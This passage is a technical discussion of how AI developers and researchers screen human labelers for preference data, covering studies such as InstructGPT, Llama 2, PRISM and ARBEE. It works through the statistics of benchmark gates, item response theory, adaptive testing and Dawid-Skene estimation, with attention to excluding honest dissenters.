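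The cutoff of 75% was also demanding for a test of quality rankings. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time about summaries, so if the ranking test was equally difficult, a typical researcher would have fallen just short. OpenAI may have used clearer examples, and the cutoff was soft enough to leave room for judgment, so it's hard to say how many good candidates it excluded. Each hiring decision mattered because the team was small. The comparison data covered 33,000 requests, or about 800 per labeler if the 40 shared them equally. Each ranking of four to nine outputs produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.

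OpenAI hired a second group of labelers from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. This group helped evaluate the models but produced no training data. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% (±1.3) of the time, compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened labelers.

OpenAI did not assign labelers to the two groups at random, and the groups did different work, so these figures don't show that the screening made the data worse. If the screened labelers' figure includes comparisons they made for training, they may have been judging harder pairs. Stiennon and colleagues had seen agreement vary from about 65% to 85% depending on the labelers and the comparisons, so such differences could easily produce a five-point gap. The instructions also changed. Labelers put helpfulness first when they made training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

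Even a proper experiment with the same result would be hard to interpret, because higher agreement isn't always better. OpenAI had looked for people alert to what different groups find offensive, and such people might disagree more because they notice more. The unscreened group might have agreed more because its members used the same shortcut, as the 2019 labelers may have done when they picked copied summaries.

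The unscreened group is more informative about the finished model. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labelers did, so OpenAI had not built a model that only its chosen labelers liked. But this was an easy test, because the screened labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, which left little room for differences in taste to show. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

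OpenAI also divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the group left out. The small difference suggests that the labelers had a lot in common, but if all five groups had passed the same screening, this test can't show how well a reward model would predict the choices of the people OpenAI turned away.

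### Meta's four entrance tests

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a longer series of tests that Meta used to choose labelers for its Llama 2 language models.

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark | What it mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answered timed questions on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, for 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two | Language skill |
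| 2 | Answered 42 questions that covered sensitive topics and ranking answers, and included two writing examples | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing | Grasp of Meta's rules, taste and writing skill |
| 3 | Graded answers and ranked different answers to the same request, in 31 questions | Agreement with the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 questions | Agreement with the team |
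| 4 | Wrote responses to at least 6 of 18 requests | An average score above 4 | Writing skill |

The third test is the closest to a benchmark gate for preference comparisons, and its pass mark is very high. Candidates had to match the Meta team on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87%. A candidate who matched the team 73% of the time, the rate at which OpenAI's researchers had matched each other on summaries, would pass about once in 20 attempts. Meta therefore either used questions with much clearer answers or admitted few people whose judgment differed from its own. It collected answers from several team members before testing candidates, so it could have dropped the questions they disagreed on, but it doesn't say whether it did.

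Meta presents the test as a check on whether candidates shared its criteria for quality. A candidate who prefers blunt answers can still apply a rule that favors polite ones, so the test is reasonable as long as nobody later treats the data as a sample of what people like.

The language tests could also wrongly exclude competent people for reasons unrelated to their preferences. Meta used the series of tests to select labelers for several kinds of work, including writing model responses, where grammar matters a great deal. If people who only compared outputs also had to pass every test, Meta would have lost some who could easily tell a helpful answer from an unhelpful one but could not write polished English. A separate test for each kind of work would avoid this.

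### PRISM and the decision not to grade taste

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, wanted to record disagreement. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about the participant's values, and two about something controversial in their community. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what a good answer was.

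Kirk and colleagues had no answer key, so they could use numerical ratings, which OpenAI had given up in 2019 partly because they were hard to grade. Kirk and colleagues wanted ratings because they show how strongly somebody prefers an answer, and accepted that scores from different people would be harder to compare. They also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer. This weakened the link between length and preference, so the researchers had less need to catch people who always choose the longest text.

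The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people do paid research studies, and set two conditions. Participants had to be fluent in English, because the task required it, and they had to live in the country where they were born, so that expatriates would not represent the local population.

Neither condition concerns taste, but the second excluded a much larger share of people in some places than in others. Prolific had 111,572 fluent English speakers in the countries concerned, and about 10% of them did not meet the second condition. It excluded 5% in the United States and 84% in the group of Asian countries combined into one study, where only 32 of 196 people remained eligible. Eighteen of the final participants came from that study. Counts of failed checks don't include people who never enter the pool, so a dataset can lose most of a group's preferences before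 labeling begins.

Kirk and colleagues reduced the imbalance by setting quotas for each region and running separate studies in different countries. Almost half of the participants still lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, because the researchers had also recruited a sample in each of those two countries to match its census. They also applied the residence condition leniently, keeping 179 participants who reported in the survey that they lived outside their country of birth, contrary to their Prolific records or the study's intention.

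Some participants did not hold two conversations of each type as instructed. Kirk and colleagues point out that these people may have misunderstood, had technical trouble or lost count, since the website showed how many conversations they had finished but not how many of each type. A company might treat this as a failed attention check. The researchers instead released all 8,011 conversations and marked a balanced subset of 6,669, from 1,246 people who had all completed at least one conversation of each type. Others can use the balanced subset or check whether the remaining 254 people had distinctive preferences.

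Releasing data with a flag is a good way to avoid wrongly excluding labelers, but it leaves whoever uses the data to find those who were wrongly admitted. When every rating is legitimate, no single rating can show that someone moved the slider at random. Kirk and colleagues found one possible warning sign. When asked what they used language models for, several participants gave answers such as "Doing Prolific tests", which may have meant taking part in studies about AI or using AI to complete paid surveys. The researchers had discouraged participants from submitting text written by a language model, and they suggest that others check whether these participants' answers differ from the rest. This is possible because each rating carries a pseudonymous identifier for the person who gave it.

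PRISM also suggests where benchmark tasks would do least harm. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and ratings varied little. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely. A test that asks people to reject a plainly false or garbled answer therefore relies on qualities that most of them say they want. This evidence is limited, because participants' survey answers were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers.

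### Accepting a range of answers

As a compromise, researchers who study perception have kept the benchmark tasks but accepted more than one answer. In *ARBEE*, Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018) paid people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch short film clips and judge one character's emotions. Participants chose from 26 emotions, such as happiness and fear, and rated the character's state from 1 to 10 on three scales, including valence (negative to positive).

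Luo and colleagues distinguished dishonest participants, who give useless answers for money, from "exotic" ones, who are sincere but answer differently from most people. They wanted to remove the dishonest participants and keep a limited number of exotic ones, whose answers could be useful for studying cultural differences. But they also admitted only people who scored above average on an empathy questionnaire, partly to reduce the number of exotic participants from the start.

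To make benchmark tasks, they took nine clips on which a small trusted group had agreed very closely and widened the range of acceptable ratings by hand. For a clip of someone who was indisputably sad, they accepted any valence rating up to 6. They hid one of these clips in each batch of 20.

This tolerance makes the test much weaker. Someone who picks a number from 1 to 10 at random has a 60% chance of landing between 1 and 6, compared with 10% if only one number is correct. It would take about five clips with a range this wide to stop as many random guessers as one clip with a single correct number. A lazy participant who always answers 5 would pass the sad clip every time. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that relaxed benchmark tasks catch a smaller share of dishonest people. Adding more clips would not have helped much, because the average participant completed far fewer than nine batches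 and so saw only a few of these clips.

They compensated with a check that needed no stored answer. If a participant said a character was happy, their valence rating had to be above the midpoint, and if they said the character was sad, it had to be below. A participant could disagree with everyone else about the clip and still pass, as long as their own answers were consistent. Two contradictions in a batch of 20 counted as a failure. The check still relied on the researchers' understanding of the words. They classed "sensitivity" as negative, for example, so someone who took it to mean tenderness could have failed.

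The penalties were also gradual. Failing either check blocked a participant for an hour. Luo and colleagues rejected the work only if a statistical comparison with other participants' ratings also suggested that the person was unreliable. By that measure, many people who had failed the checks were quite reliable. The measure depends on how people's answers relate to one another, so it isn't independent proof of honesty, but the result gives a company reason to look for further evidence before dismissing somebody over a benchmark task.

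More than 300 people rated each of the nine benchmark clips, so their ratings help test whether competent people share the consensus of a trusted group, as Scale AI had also assumed. Average valence ratings differed significantly between ethnic groups on seven of the clips. On one, the average was 6.30 among Asian participants, 5.09 among African American participants and 4.97 among White participants. If the accepted range for that clip had stopped at 6, the average Asian rating would have been outside it. Luo and colleagues suggest that Asian participants tended to interpret other people's emotions more positively. About a fifth of participants were in India, so differences in language or in the use of rating scales could also be responsible. Either way, a trusted group from one background could set a range that seems generous to its members but that more people from another background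 would fall outside.

Ying, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2022), in *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment*, used a different method when collecting opinions on video call quality. They had people rate 90 videos in a pilot study and chose five of these at random as benchmark tasks. They then correlated each participant's ratings with the pilot scores. Correlation ignores whether somebody is generally harsh or generous, so a participant who rates every video 20 points lower than the pilot group did still gets a perfect correlation. The median correlation in the final data was 0.845. With only five videos, however, somebody who rates at random will reach a correlation of 0.8 roughly one time in 20.

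Ying and colleagues also repeated five videos to check whether participants rated them consistently. They stopped people whose videos kept freezing because of a poor internet connection, but let them try again later, since a poor connection doesn't indicate bad faith.

Either method is hard to apply to an ordinary preference comparison, because a choice between two outputs has no middle range to accept and no scale on which to be harsh or generous. A developer would have to ask how strongly labelers prefer an output, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their nine-point scale. The developer could then fail only those who strongly preferred the wrong output, say by answering 7, 8 or 9. A sincere labeler who mildly preferred the wrong output would pass, but somebody who picked a number at random would also pass two times in three, compared with one time in two if they chose between the outputs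 at random.

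## The arithmetic of passing and failing a benchmark gate

Before testing anyone, a developer can estimate how many guessers will pass a benchmark gate by luck and how many honest labelers will fail it.

Let $p$ be the chance that a labeler matches the stored answer on one benchmark task. On a test of $n$ tasks, the chance of matching a particular set of $k$ tasks and missing the rest is $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sets, and the labeler passes with any score from the pass mark $m$ upwards, so

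$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This sum is the upper tail of the binomial distribution. It assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout the test and that one answer doesn't affect the next. Real labelers get tired and miss several tasks in a row, so their scores probably vary more than the formula predicts.

### Twenty tasks and three groups

Suppose a test has 20 two-way comparisons, and guessers match the stored answer 50% of the time, honest labelers with majority tastes 85% of the time, and dissenting labelers 65% of the time. These rates are illustrative, but the chances of passing can be calculated exactly from them.

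| Pass mark | Guessers (50%) | Dissenting labelers (65%) | Majority-taste labelers (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 25% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 42% | 98% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 12% | 83% |

The two higher marks match defaults reported for CrowdFlower. Hui and Berberich gave the default threshold as 70%, or 14 of 20, while Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, gave it as 80%, or 16 of 20. Bragg and colleagues also looked at three research projects that had paid crowd workers for the same kind of language task, with thresholds of 67%, 80% and 85%. They wrote that people usually choose such settings by gut instinct.

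Suppose that 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 are guessers, 750 have majority tastes and 150 are dissenting labelers. A pass mark of 12 admits about 25 guessers, 749 majority-taste labelers and 114 dissenting labelers. A pass mark of 16 admits about one guesser, 622 majority-taste labelers and 18 dissenting labelers. At the higher mark, dissenting labelers fall from 15% of applicants to under 3% of those who pass, and 359 people are turned away, 260 of whom (72%) are honest.

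Raising the mark from 12 to 16 excludes another 25 guessers and another 223 honest people, about nine for each guesser. That could still be worthwhile if honest labelers were easy to replace and the developer wanted only the majority's taste, but it is a bad choice for anyone who wants to know how people disagree. If every majority-taste labeler picks A and every dissenting labeler picks B, the honest applicants split five to one, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. The honest applicants who pass the stricter gate split 35 to one, and the gap is about 3.6.

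Labelers may succeed less than 85% of the time on ordinary comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. By the same calculation as for pairs of OpenAI's researchers, this would happen if each person made their usual choice 80% of the time. Someone whose usual choices all matched the answer key would then score only 80% on average, and would miss a pass mark of 16 more than a third of the time. The sample was tiny, and people could answer "about the same", so 80% is only a rough guide. The researchers then tested models only on comparisons where people had called one response much better, because weaker preferences were too inconsistent.

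### Why the items matter more than the mark

Suppose the developer replaces the 20 comparisons with clearer ones, on which both honest groups match the stored answer 95% of the time. At a pass mark of 16, 99.7% of each honest group passes, and still only 0.6% of guessers do. No pass mark could have achieved this with the original items, because a mark of 12 let in a quarter of the guessers and still excluded a quarter of the dissenting labelers.

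*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends benchmark tasks whose answers are close to certain. If thoughtful people split evenly on an item, a thoughtful labeler has the same chance of matching the answer key as someone flipping a coin, so the item only adds noise to the score.

However, clear items rarely screen out people with limited skill. Such a person might score 90% on them and would then reach a pass mark of 16 about 96% of the time. A developer who uses only clear items therefore stops excluding dissenters, but also excludes very few under-qualified people.

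Evidence from a real workforce suggests how large this problem can be. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) analysed 250,000 answers by 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. It divided both the workers and the tasks into nine groups by error rate. The worst group of workers had an error rate 4 percentage points higher than the best group's on the easiest tasks and 50 points higher on the hardest.

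This is weaker evidence for hard benchmark tasks than it seems, because Abraham and colleagues counted the majority's answer as correct. An able worker who often disagreed with the majority would have landed in one of the worse groups, and the gap would have been widest on the tasks that divided people most, so some of those 50 points could reflect dissent. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) does advise making entry tests hard enough that nobody can pass without fully understanding the instructions.

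Offering more options is an easier improvement. With four outputs, a guesser matches the key only 25% of the time and reaches 12 of 20 about once in 1,000 attempts. The developer can then lower the pass mark. At 10 of 20, 1.4% of guessers pass, along with 95% of dissenting labelers if they still match the key 65% of the time. Their match rate might fall, however, because extra options also give honest people more ways to differ. If it fell to 50%, 59% of them would pass at 10, far more than the 12% who pass the two-option test at 16 but fewer than the 76% who pass it at 12.

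### What agreement among trusted labelers guarantees

Developers need some way to find the clear items. Scale AI's method was to show comparisons to several trusted labelers and keep those on which they almost all agreed. Suppose that five trusted labelers must all agree, and that honest people in general split 70/30 on an item. If the five are like a random sample of honest people, the item becomes a benchmark task with probability

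$$0.7^5 + 0.3^5 \approx 0.17$$

Once the task is in the set, it marks 30% of honest people wrong. Very occasionally, all five pick the minority's answer, and the task then marks 70% of honest people wrong.

The results are quite sensitive to small changes in the rule. If only four of the five labelers must agree, which is closer to Scale AI's "almost all", the 70/30 item enters 56% of the time and a 50/50 item enters 37.5% of the time. If ten labelers must all agree, the 70/30 item enters only 3% of the time. But that rule also excludes 40% of the items on which 95% of people agree, and the company pays for ten judgements on every candidate.

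The result also depends on the tasks the company can choose from. To simulate a realistic workload, Abraham and colleagues used two-way tasks on which the majority's share ranged evenly from 55% to 80%, which they say closely matched Microsoft's data. Requiring five people from the same workforce to agree unanimously would admit 16% of these tasks, and a new worker would match the stored answer on only about 70% of those admitted. Without any selection, a worker matches the majority's answer 67.5% of the time, so requiring unanimity barely helps when the pool contains no very clear tasks. Trusted labelers should do better, because some of the splits in Microsoft's data presumably came from careless work.

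All of these figures are correct only if the trusted labelers answer independently. Suppose the 70/30 split comes from two stable tastes, and the company recruited all five labelers from the larger group. They will agree every time, so the item enters the benchmark with near certainty instead of 17% of the time. Adding more labelers with the same taste doesn't change this. If all five belong to the smaller group, the company stores the minority's answer as the correct one and penalises labelers who share the majority's taste.

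A few such items are enough to ruin a test. Suppose that honest labelers match the key 95% of the time on each of 20 tasks, except that dissenters prefer the other output on four tasks and match the key only 5% of the time on those. With a pass mark of 16, the dissenters' chance of passing is 51%, compared with 99.7% for the other honest labelers. With six such tasks, the dissenters' chance falls below 2%.

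Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowd workers with screened experts using MultiPref, a dataset in which two people from each group judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. On 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, but on 9.2% of these the two pairs chose opposite winners. If a benchmark used the experts' agreed answers as its key, a pair of crowd workers could therefore jointly contradict the key on about two items in 20.

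Jha interprets this as a difference between the two groups, but chance could explain it too. If experts and crowd workers had identical tastes and split 80/20 on every comparison, the two pairs would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time when both were unanimous. Either way, agreement between two trusted people is weak evidence that an item has a right answer.

Jha also found that the experts' labels and the crowd's labels ranked six AI models in the same order, because most of the differences averaged out. A company that tested its answer key by checking whether it produced a sensible ranking could therefore miss the problem. A benchmark gate scores each person separately on a handful of items, so averaging across people can't cancel out the differences.

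### Difficulty, discrimination and biased items

Item response theory, which Scale AI mentioned in its account of the 2019 project, replaces the single success rate $p$ with a curve for each item. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, give the standard three-parameter version, in which a person of ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

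$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the item's difficulty. A higher value shifts the curve to the right, so people need more ability to do equally well. The discrimination $\alpha$ sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. The guessing parameter $c$ is the score that somebody with no ability gets by luck, so it is about 0.5 for two outputs and 0.25 for four. Setting $c$ to zero gives the two-parameter version, and also fixing $\alpha$ at 1 gives the Rasch model, the simplest version.

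Suppose $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, and compare a skilled labeler at $\theta = 2$ with an under-qualified one at $\theta = 0$. On an easy item with $\beta = -2$, the skilled labeler is almost always right and the under-qualified one is right 99% of the time. On a harder item with $\beta = 1$, the skilled labeler is right 94% of the time and the under-qualified one 56%. In a test of 20 of these harder items with a pass mark of 16, 99% of skilled labelers pass and 2% of under-qualified ones do. If all 20 items were easy, nearly everyone in both groups would pass.

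Hard items barely distinguish an under-qualified labeler from one who clicks at random, who would still score 50%. A company that wants to train the first and dismiss the second needs some easy items as well. The hard items should be hard because they take skill, like spotting a subtle arithmetic error, rather than because tastes differ.

A fourth parameter can help to separate the two kinds of difficulty. The standard curve rises towards 100%, which implies that a sufficiently able person is always right. The fourth parameter lets the curve level off at a lower ceiling. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes earlier research that used this ceiling to filter out unsolvable test questions. A preference item with a ceiling of 70% would be a poor benchmark task, however able the labelers.

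The estimates can still mislead, because the model usually learns people's abilities from the same answers. If most items reward majority taste, the model gives dissenting labelers a low $\theta$. An item that divides people by taste then gets a high discrimination estimate, because getting it right goes with high estimated ability. High discrimination only means that an item separates people who do well on the whole test from people who do badly.

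Test designers have a separate check for this. They call an item biased, or more neutrally say it shows differential functioning, if groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Take the earlier comparison about why the sky is blue, with the accurate but overlong Output A as the stored answer. Suppose science teachers and parents of small children are equally good at spotting errors of fact. If 90% of the teachers pick A but only 60% of the parents do, the item is biased against the parents. A difference in the two groups' overall pass rates wouldn't prove bias, because one group might be less skilled.

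To look for such items, a company can match people from the two groups by their scores on the rest of the test, then compare their answers on the item. If matched people answer differently, someone should read the item and decide why. The item may still be fair, since it may test a relevant skill that the rest of the test leaves out.

Removing a few biased items can repair a gate. In the earlier example, four of the 20 tasks were biased, and 51% of dissenting labelers passed. If the company drops those four and keeps the pass mark at about the same percentage, 13 of the remaining 16, 99% pass. Unfortunately, the matching method requires knowing who belongs to which group, and dissenting taste doesn't always follow age, nationality or anything else a company records. Matching also fails if the whole test is slanted in the same direction, because a dissenting labeler's score on the other items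 is then too low as well.

### Shortcuts that are usually right

With the longest-option habit that Scale AI found in 2019, the mix of items again decides who passes. Suppose that picking the longer output gives the stored answer on 80% of comparisons, and that each labeler gets 20 benchmark tasks drawn at random from a large stock. A labeler who follows this rule without reading has about a 63% chance of reaching a pass mark of 16. If everyone got the same 20 tasks, these labelers would all pass or all fail, depending on how many of the tasks fit the rule.

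Raising the pass mark is a poor defence against rule-followers. At 18 out of 20, a rule-follower still passes 21% of the time, while a majority-taste labeler from the first example, who matches the key 85% of the time, passes only 40% of the time. Adding counter-examples, as Scale AI did, works much better. If the company chooses items so that the rule is right on only 40% of them, a rule-follower scores at least 16 out of 20 about three times in 10,000, while an honest reader who matches 95% of the answers does so 99.7% of the time.

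To get there, the company needs 12 counter-examples in every 20 items instead of four. They may be hard to find, since only a fifth of ordinary comparisons break the rule and only some of those will be clear. Depending on the instructions, the right answer may also be a matter of taste. A short, vivid sentence can plainly beat a long, empty one if labelers are asked for the most descriptive text. But if they are asked only which answer is better, a test full of counter-examples may exclude people who sincerely like longer answers along with those who never read them.

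### Testing more when in doubt

A fixed test of 20 items treats everyone alike, although some labelers reveal themselves much sooner. A company can instead update its estimate after every answer. Suppose for now that every labeler is either a guesser, with a 50% success rate, or diligent, with an 85% success rate, and that one in ten is a guesser. After $r$ right and $w$ wrong answers, Bayes' rule gives

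$$\frac{P(\text{guesser})}{P(\text{diligent})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \left(\frac{0.50}{0.85}\right)^{r} \times \left(\frac{0.50}{0.15}\right)^{w}$$

If a labeler misses the first item, the probability that they are guessing rises from 10% to 27%, and a second miss raises it to 55%. Five right answers in a row instead lower it from 10% to 0.8%, and a miss after that raises it to only 2.5%.

Another test is worth giving when its result could change the decision. At 0.8%, one more answer would not change it, so the labeler should mostly get real work, but at 27%, two or three more answers could settle it either way. This supports Scale AI's practice of sending more benchmark tasks to labelers whose work seemed to be slipping. Scale AI later added a Bayesian model to its system for deciding which labelers were good.

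Bragg and colleagues worked out a policy of this kind in detail. They assume that each worker is either skilled or unskilled and may at some point stop trying and start guessing. After each answer, their software gives the worker a test question, gives them real work, or dismisses them, whichever has the highest expected long-run value. In simulations, it tested new workers heavily, then inserted about one test in every six questions, and tested again after a miss. When the simulated workers never stopped trying, the best plan was to do all the testing at the start.

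They also replayed the policy on answers that real workers had given when matching names in a sentence to Wikipedia entries. On one dataset, 79.8% of the answers were correct with no testing, 87.5% with a fixed test at the start, and 90.8% with the adaptive policy. The gains were smaller on another dataset (84.9%, 86.8% and 87.7%), partly because the weaker workers there tended to leave early on their own. The adaptive policy gave each worker about as many tests as the fixed one but dismissed people more readily, so it also collected fewer answers.

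Bragg and colleagues say that their method doesn't suit subjective questions, and the formula above shows why. A miss raises the odds that a labeler is guessing by much more than a match lowers them, and the two effects balance at a success rate of about 69%. Anyone below that rate looks more like a guesser as testing continues. For a dissenting labeler who matches 65 of 100 stored answers, the formula gives a probability above 99% of guessing, although a real guesser would hardly ever score 65.

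The mistake arises because the model has only two categories. If we add a third for dissenting labelers, with a 65% success rate and the proportions from the earlier pool, the same 65 matches give a probability of guessing below 1%. Dissenting labelers are still harder to tell from guessers than majority-taste labelers are, because each answer provides only about a sixth as much evidence. The model also can't distinguish a dissenting labeler from an under-qualified one who scores 65%.

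Frequent testing can be unfair to majority-taste labelers as well. One of the fixed policies that Bragg and colleagues simulated gave four test questions at the start and dismissed anyone who missed more than one. A labeler who answers 85% of questions correctly has an 89% chance of passing. If a company gave five such tests and scored each separately, only 56% of these labelers would pass all five. Scoring the same 20 answers together, with a pass mark of 16, would keep 83%. The company should therefore keep a running record of each labeler's answers instead of scoring each batch separately.

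### How many benchmark tasks to use

The number of tasks a gate needs depends on how far apart guessers and honest labelers score. With two-way comparisons, if guessers score 50% and honest labelers score 85%, 18 tasks with a pass mark of 13 keep the chances of passing a guesser and of failing an honest labeler each below 5%. If honest labelers score 65%, the gate needs nearly 120 tasks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* suggests somewhere between a few tens and a hundred.

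Adding tasks helps only if the pass mark lies between the expected scores of guessers and dissenting labelers. With a pass mark of 60 out of 100, about 3% of guessers and 87% of dissenting labelers pass, so fewer guessers and more dissenting labelers get through than with 12 out of 20. With a pass mark of 80%, lengthening the test from 20 tasks to 100 reduces the share of dissenting labelers who pass from 12% to about 0.1%.

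Every benchmark task also takes time that the labeler could have spent on a real one. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied this tradeoff for people who estimate quantities such as prices. They assumed that each person has a constant bias, say a habit of guessing too low, plus random error. A requester uses $k$ control questions with known answers to estimate the bias, then subtracts it from the person's other answers. If each person answers $\ell$ questions in total, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

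$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{\ell - k}$$

The numerator falls as more control questions make the estimate of the bias more precise, while the denominator shrinks because fewer questions are left for real work. Setting the derivative to zero gives $k = \sqrt{\ell+1} - 1$, or roughly the square root of $\ell$. For 100 questions, the best whole number is 9. Using 1 control question would make the error 65% larger, and using 50 would make it 67% larger. Using 20, CrowdFlower's default proportion, would make it only about 7% larger. By this rule, a test of 20 tasks suits somebody who will answer about 400 questions.

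If people also differ in how erratic they are, the requester has more to estimate, and the best number for 100 questions rises to about 15. Liu and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of American football scores and on students' guesses at the prices of household goods. It fitted the football forecasts surprisingly well. For the price guesses, the best number was somewhat higher than predicted, but the difference hardly mattered.

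*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) restates the result as a rule of thumb, on the condition that the requester judges people by the control questions alone. Another condition matters for preference data, because Liu and colleagues' method corrects people's answers and keeps everybody, whereas a benchmark gate either keeps or removes each person. Somebody who always guesses prices 20% too low is useful once the requester knows about the habit, but a gate would discard that person's work. The square-root rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a gate has enough tasks to be fair.

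Liu and colleagues also analysed a method that scores people on all their answers at once, including those to questions with no stored answer. When its assumptions hold and there are many questions, it needs hardly any control questions. When its model wrongly assumed that nobody was biased, it needed almost half the questions to be controls and still did worse than the simpler method.

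## Theories of scoring labelers without an answer key

A company without an answer key can still score labelers by comparing their choices with one another. This requires several people to judge the same comparisons, so a project that collects one label per comparison needs a shared subset, like the one OpenAI used in 2020. Statisticians use these overlapping labels to estimate the answers and the labelers' error rates together, and economists use them to design payments that reward honest reports.

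Suppose five labelers judge the same eight comparisons. In comparisons 1 to 4, one output contains a factual error. In comparisons 5 to 8, both outputs are accurate and differ only in tone. Ana, Ben and Carla read everything and like the same tone. Dina also reads everything but likes the opposite tone. Erik always clicks the left-hand output, A, without reading.

| Labeler | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
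|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Carla (each) | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Dina | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | A |
| Erik | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |

Ana, Ben and Carla always match the majority. Dina and Erik each match it four times out of eight. A company that wants honest opinions should keep Dina and dismiss Erik, but the only data its software has are the letters in the table.

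### Estimating answers and errors together

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) worked on patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their model gives each observer an error matrix, a table of how often that person records each possible answer, given the true one. For a two-way comparison, the matrix gives the chances that labeler $i$ picks A or B when A is better and when B is better. Each entry, $\mu_i(c \mid l)$, is the chance that labeler $i$ chooses $c$ when the true answer is $l$.

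Estimating the error matrices requires the true answers, and estimating the true answers requires the error matrices. Dawid and Skene get around this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with rough answers, for instance the majority's.
2. Treat those answers as true and count each labeler's errors against them.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to labelers who make fewer errors.
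4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

If both answers are equally likely beforehand, step 3 uses the formula

$$P(\text{answer is } l) \propto \prod_i \mu_i(c_i \mid l)$$

where $c_i$ is the choice that labeler $i$ made.

In the example, the majority's answers are A, B, A, B and so on, and Ana, Ben and Carla always match them. Dina picks A on two of the four comparisons where the estimated answer is A, and on two of the four where it is B. Her choice is equally likely whichever answer is true, so it cancels out of the formula. Erik's choice cancels out too, because he picks A every time. The estimated answers don't change in the next round, so the calculation stops, with Dina's and Erik's choices given no weight.

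Labelers with more unusual tastes can do even worse. If a labeler is right with probability $p$ whichever answer is true, their vote has a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The weight is 1.73 for a labeler who is right 85% of the time, 0.62 at 65%, and zero at 50%. A dissenting labeler who matches the estimated answers only 20% of the time gets a weight of −1.39, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

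### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

It may seem surprising that anyone can measure accuracy without a single known answer. Suppose that two labelers, right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

$$2P(\text{agree}) - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

With three labelers, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. If we write $e_{12}$ for the left-hand side for labelers 1 and 2, then

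$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{e_{12}\,e_{13}}{e_{23}}$$

Suppose labelers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. The right-hand side is $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so labeler 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

Votes alone can't show whether labelers are mostly right or mostly wrong, because reversing every correct answer and every labeler's accuracy would produce the same agreement rates. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) face a more general version of this ambiguity. They split labelers into three groups and use patterns of agreement between the groups to get good starting estimates for Dawid and Skene's method, which can otherwise settle on a poor solution. To tell which answer is which, they assume that each group, on average, picks the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. *Data coding and diagnostic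 accuracy models*, in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, suggests a starting assumption equivalent to 83% accuracy on two-way questions.

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 copy each other, so they always agree, and each agrees with labeler 3 60% of the time. The formula gives the copiers an accuracy of 100% and labeler 3 an accuracy of 60%, even if labeler 3 is the only one who reads the outputs. Two honest people with identical tastes would produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method comes close to the best possible accuracy, but the proof assumes that labelers err independently and that each comparison has a true answer, which many preference comparisons do not.

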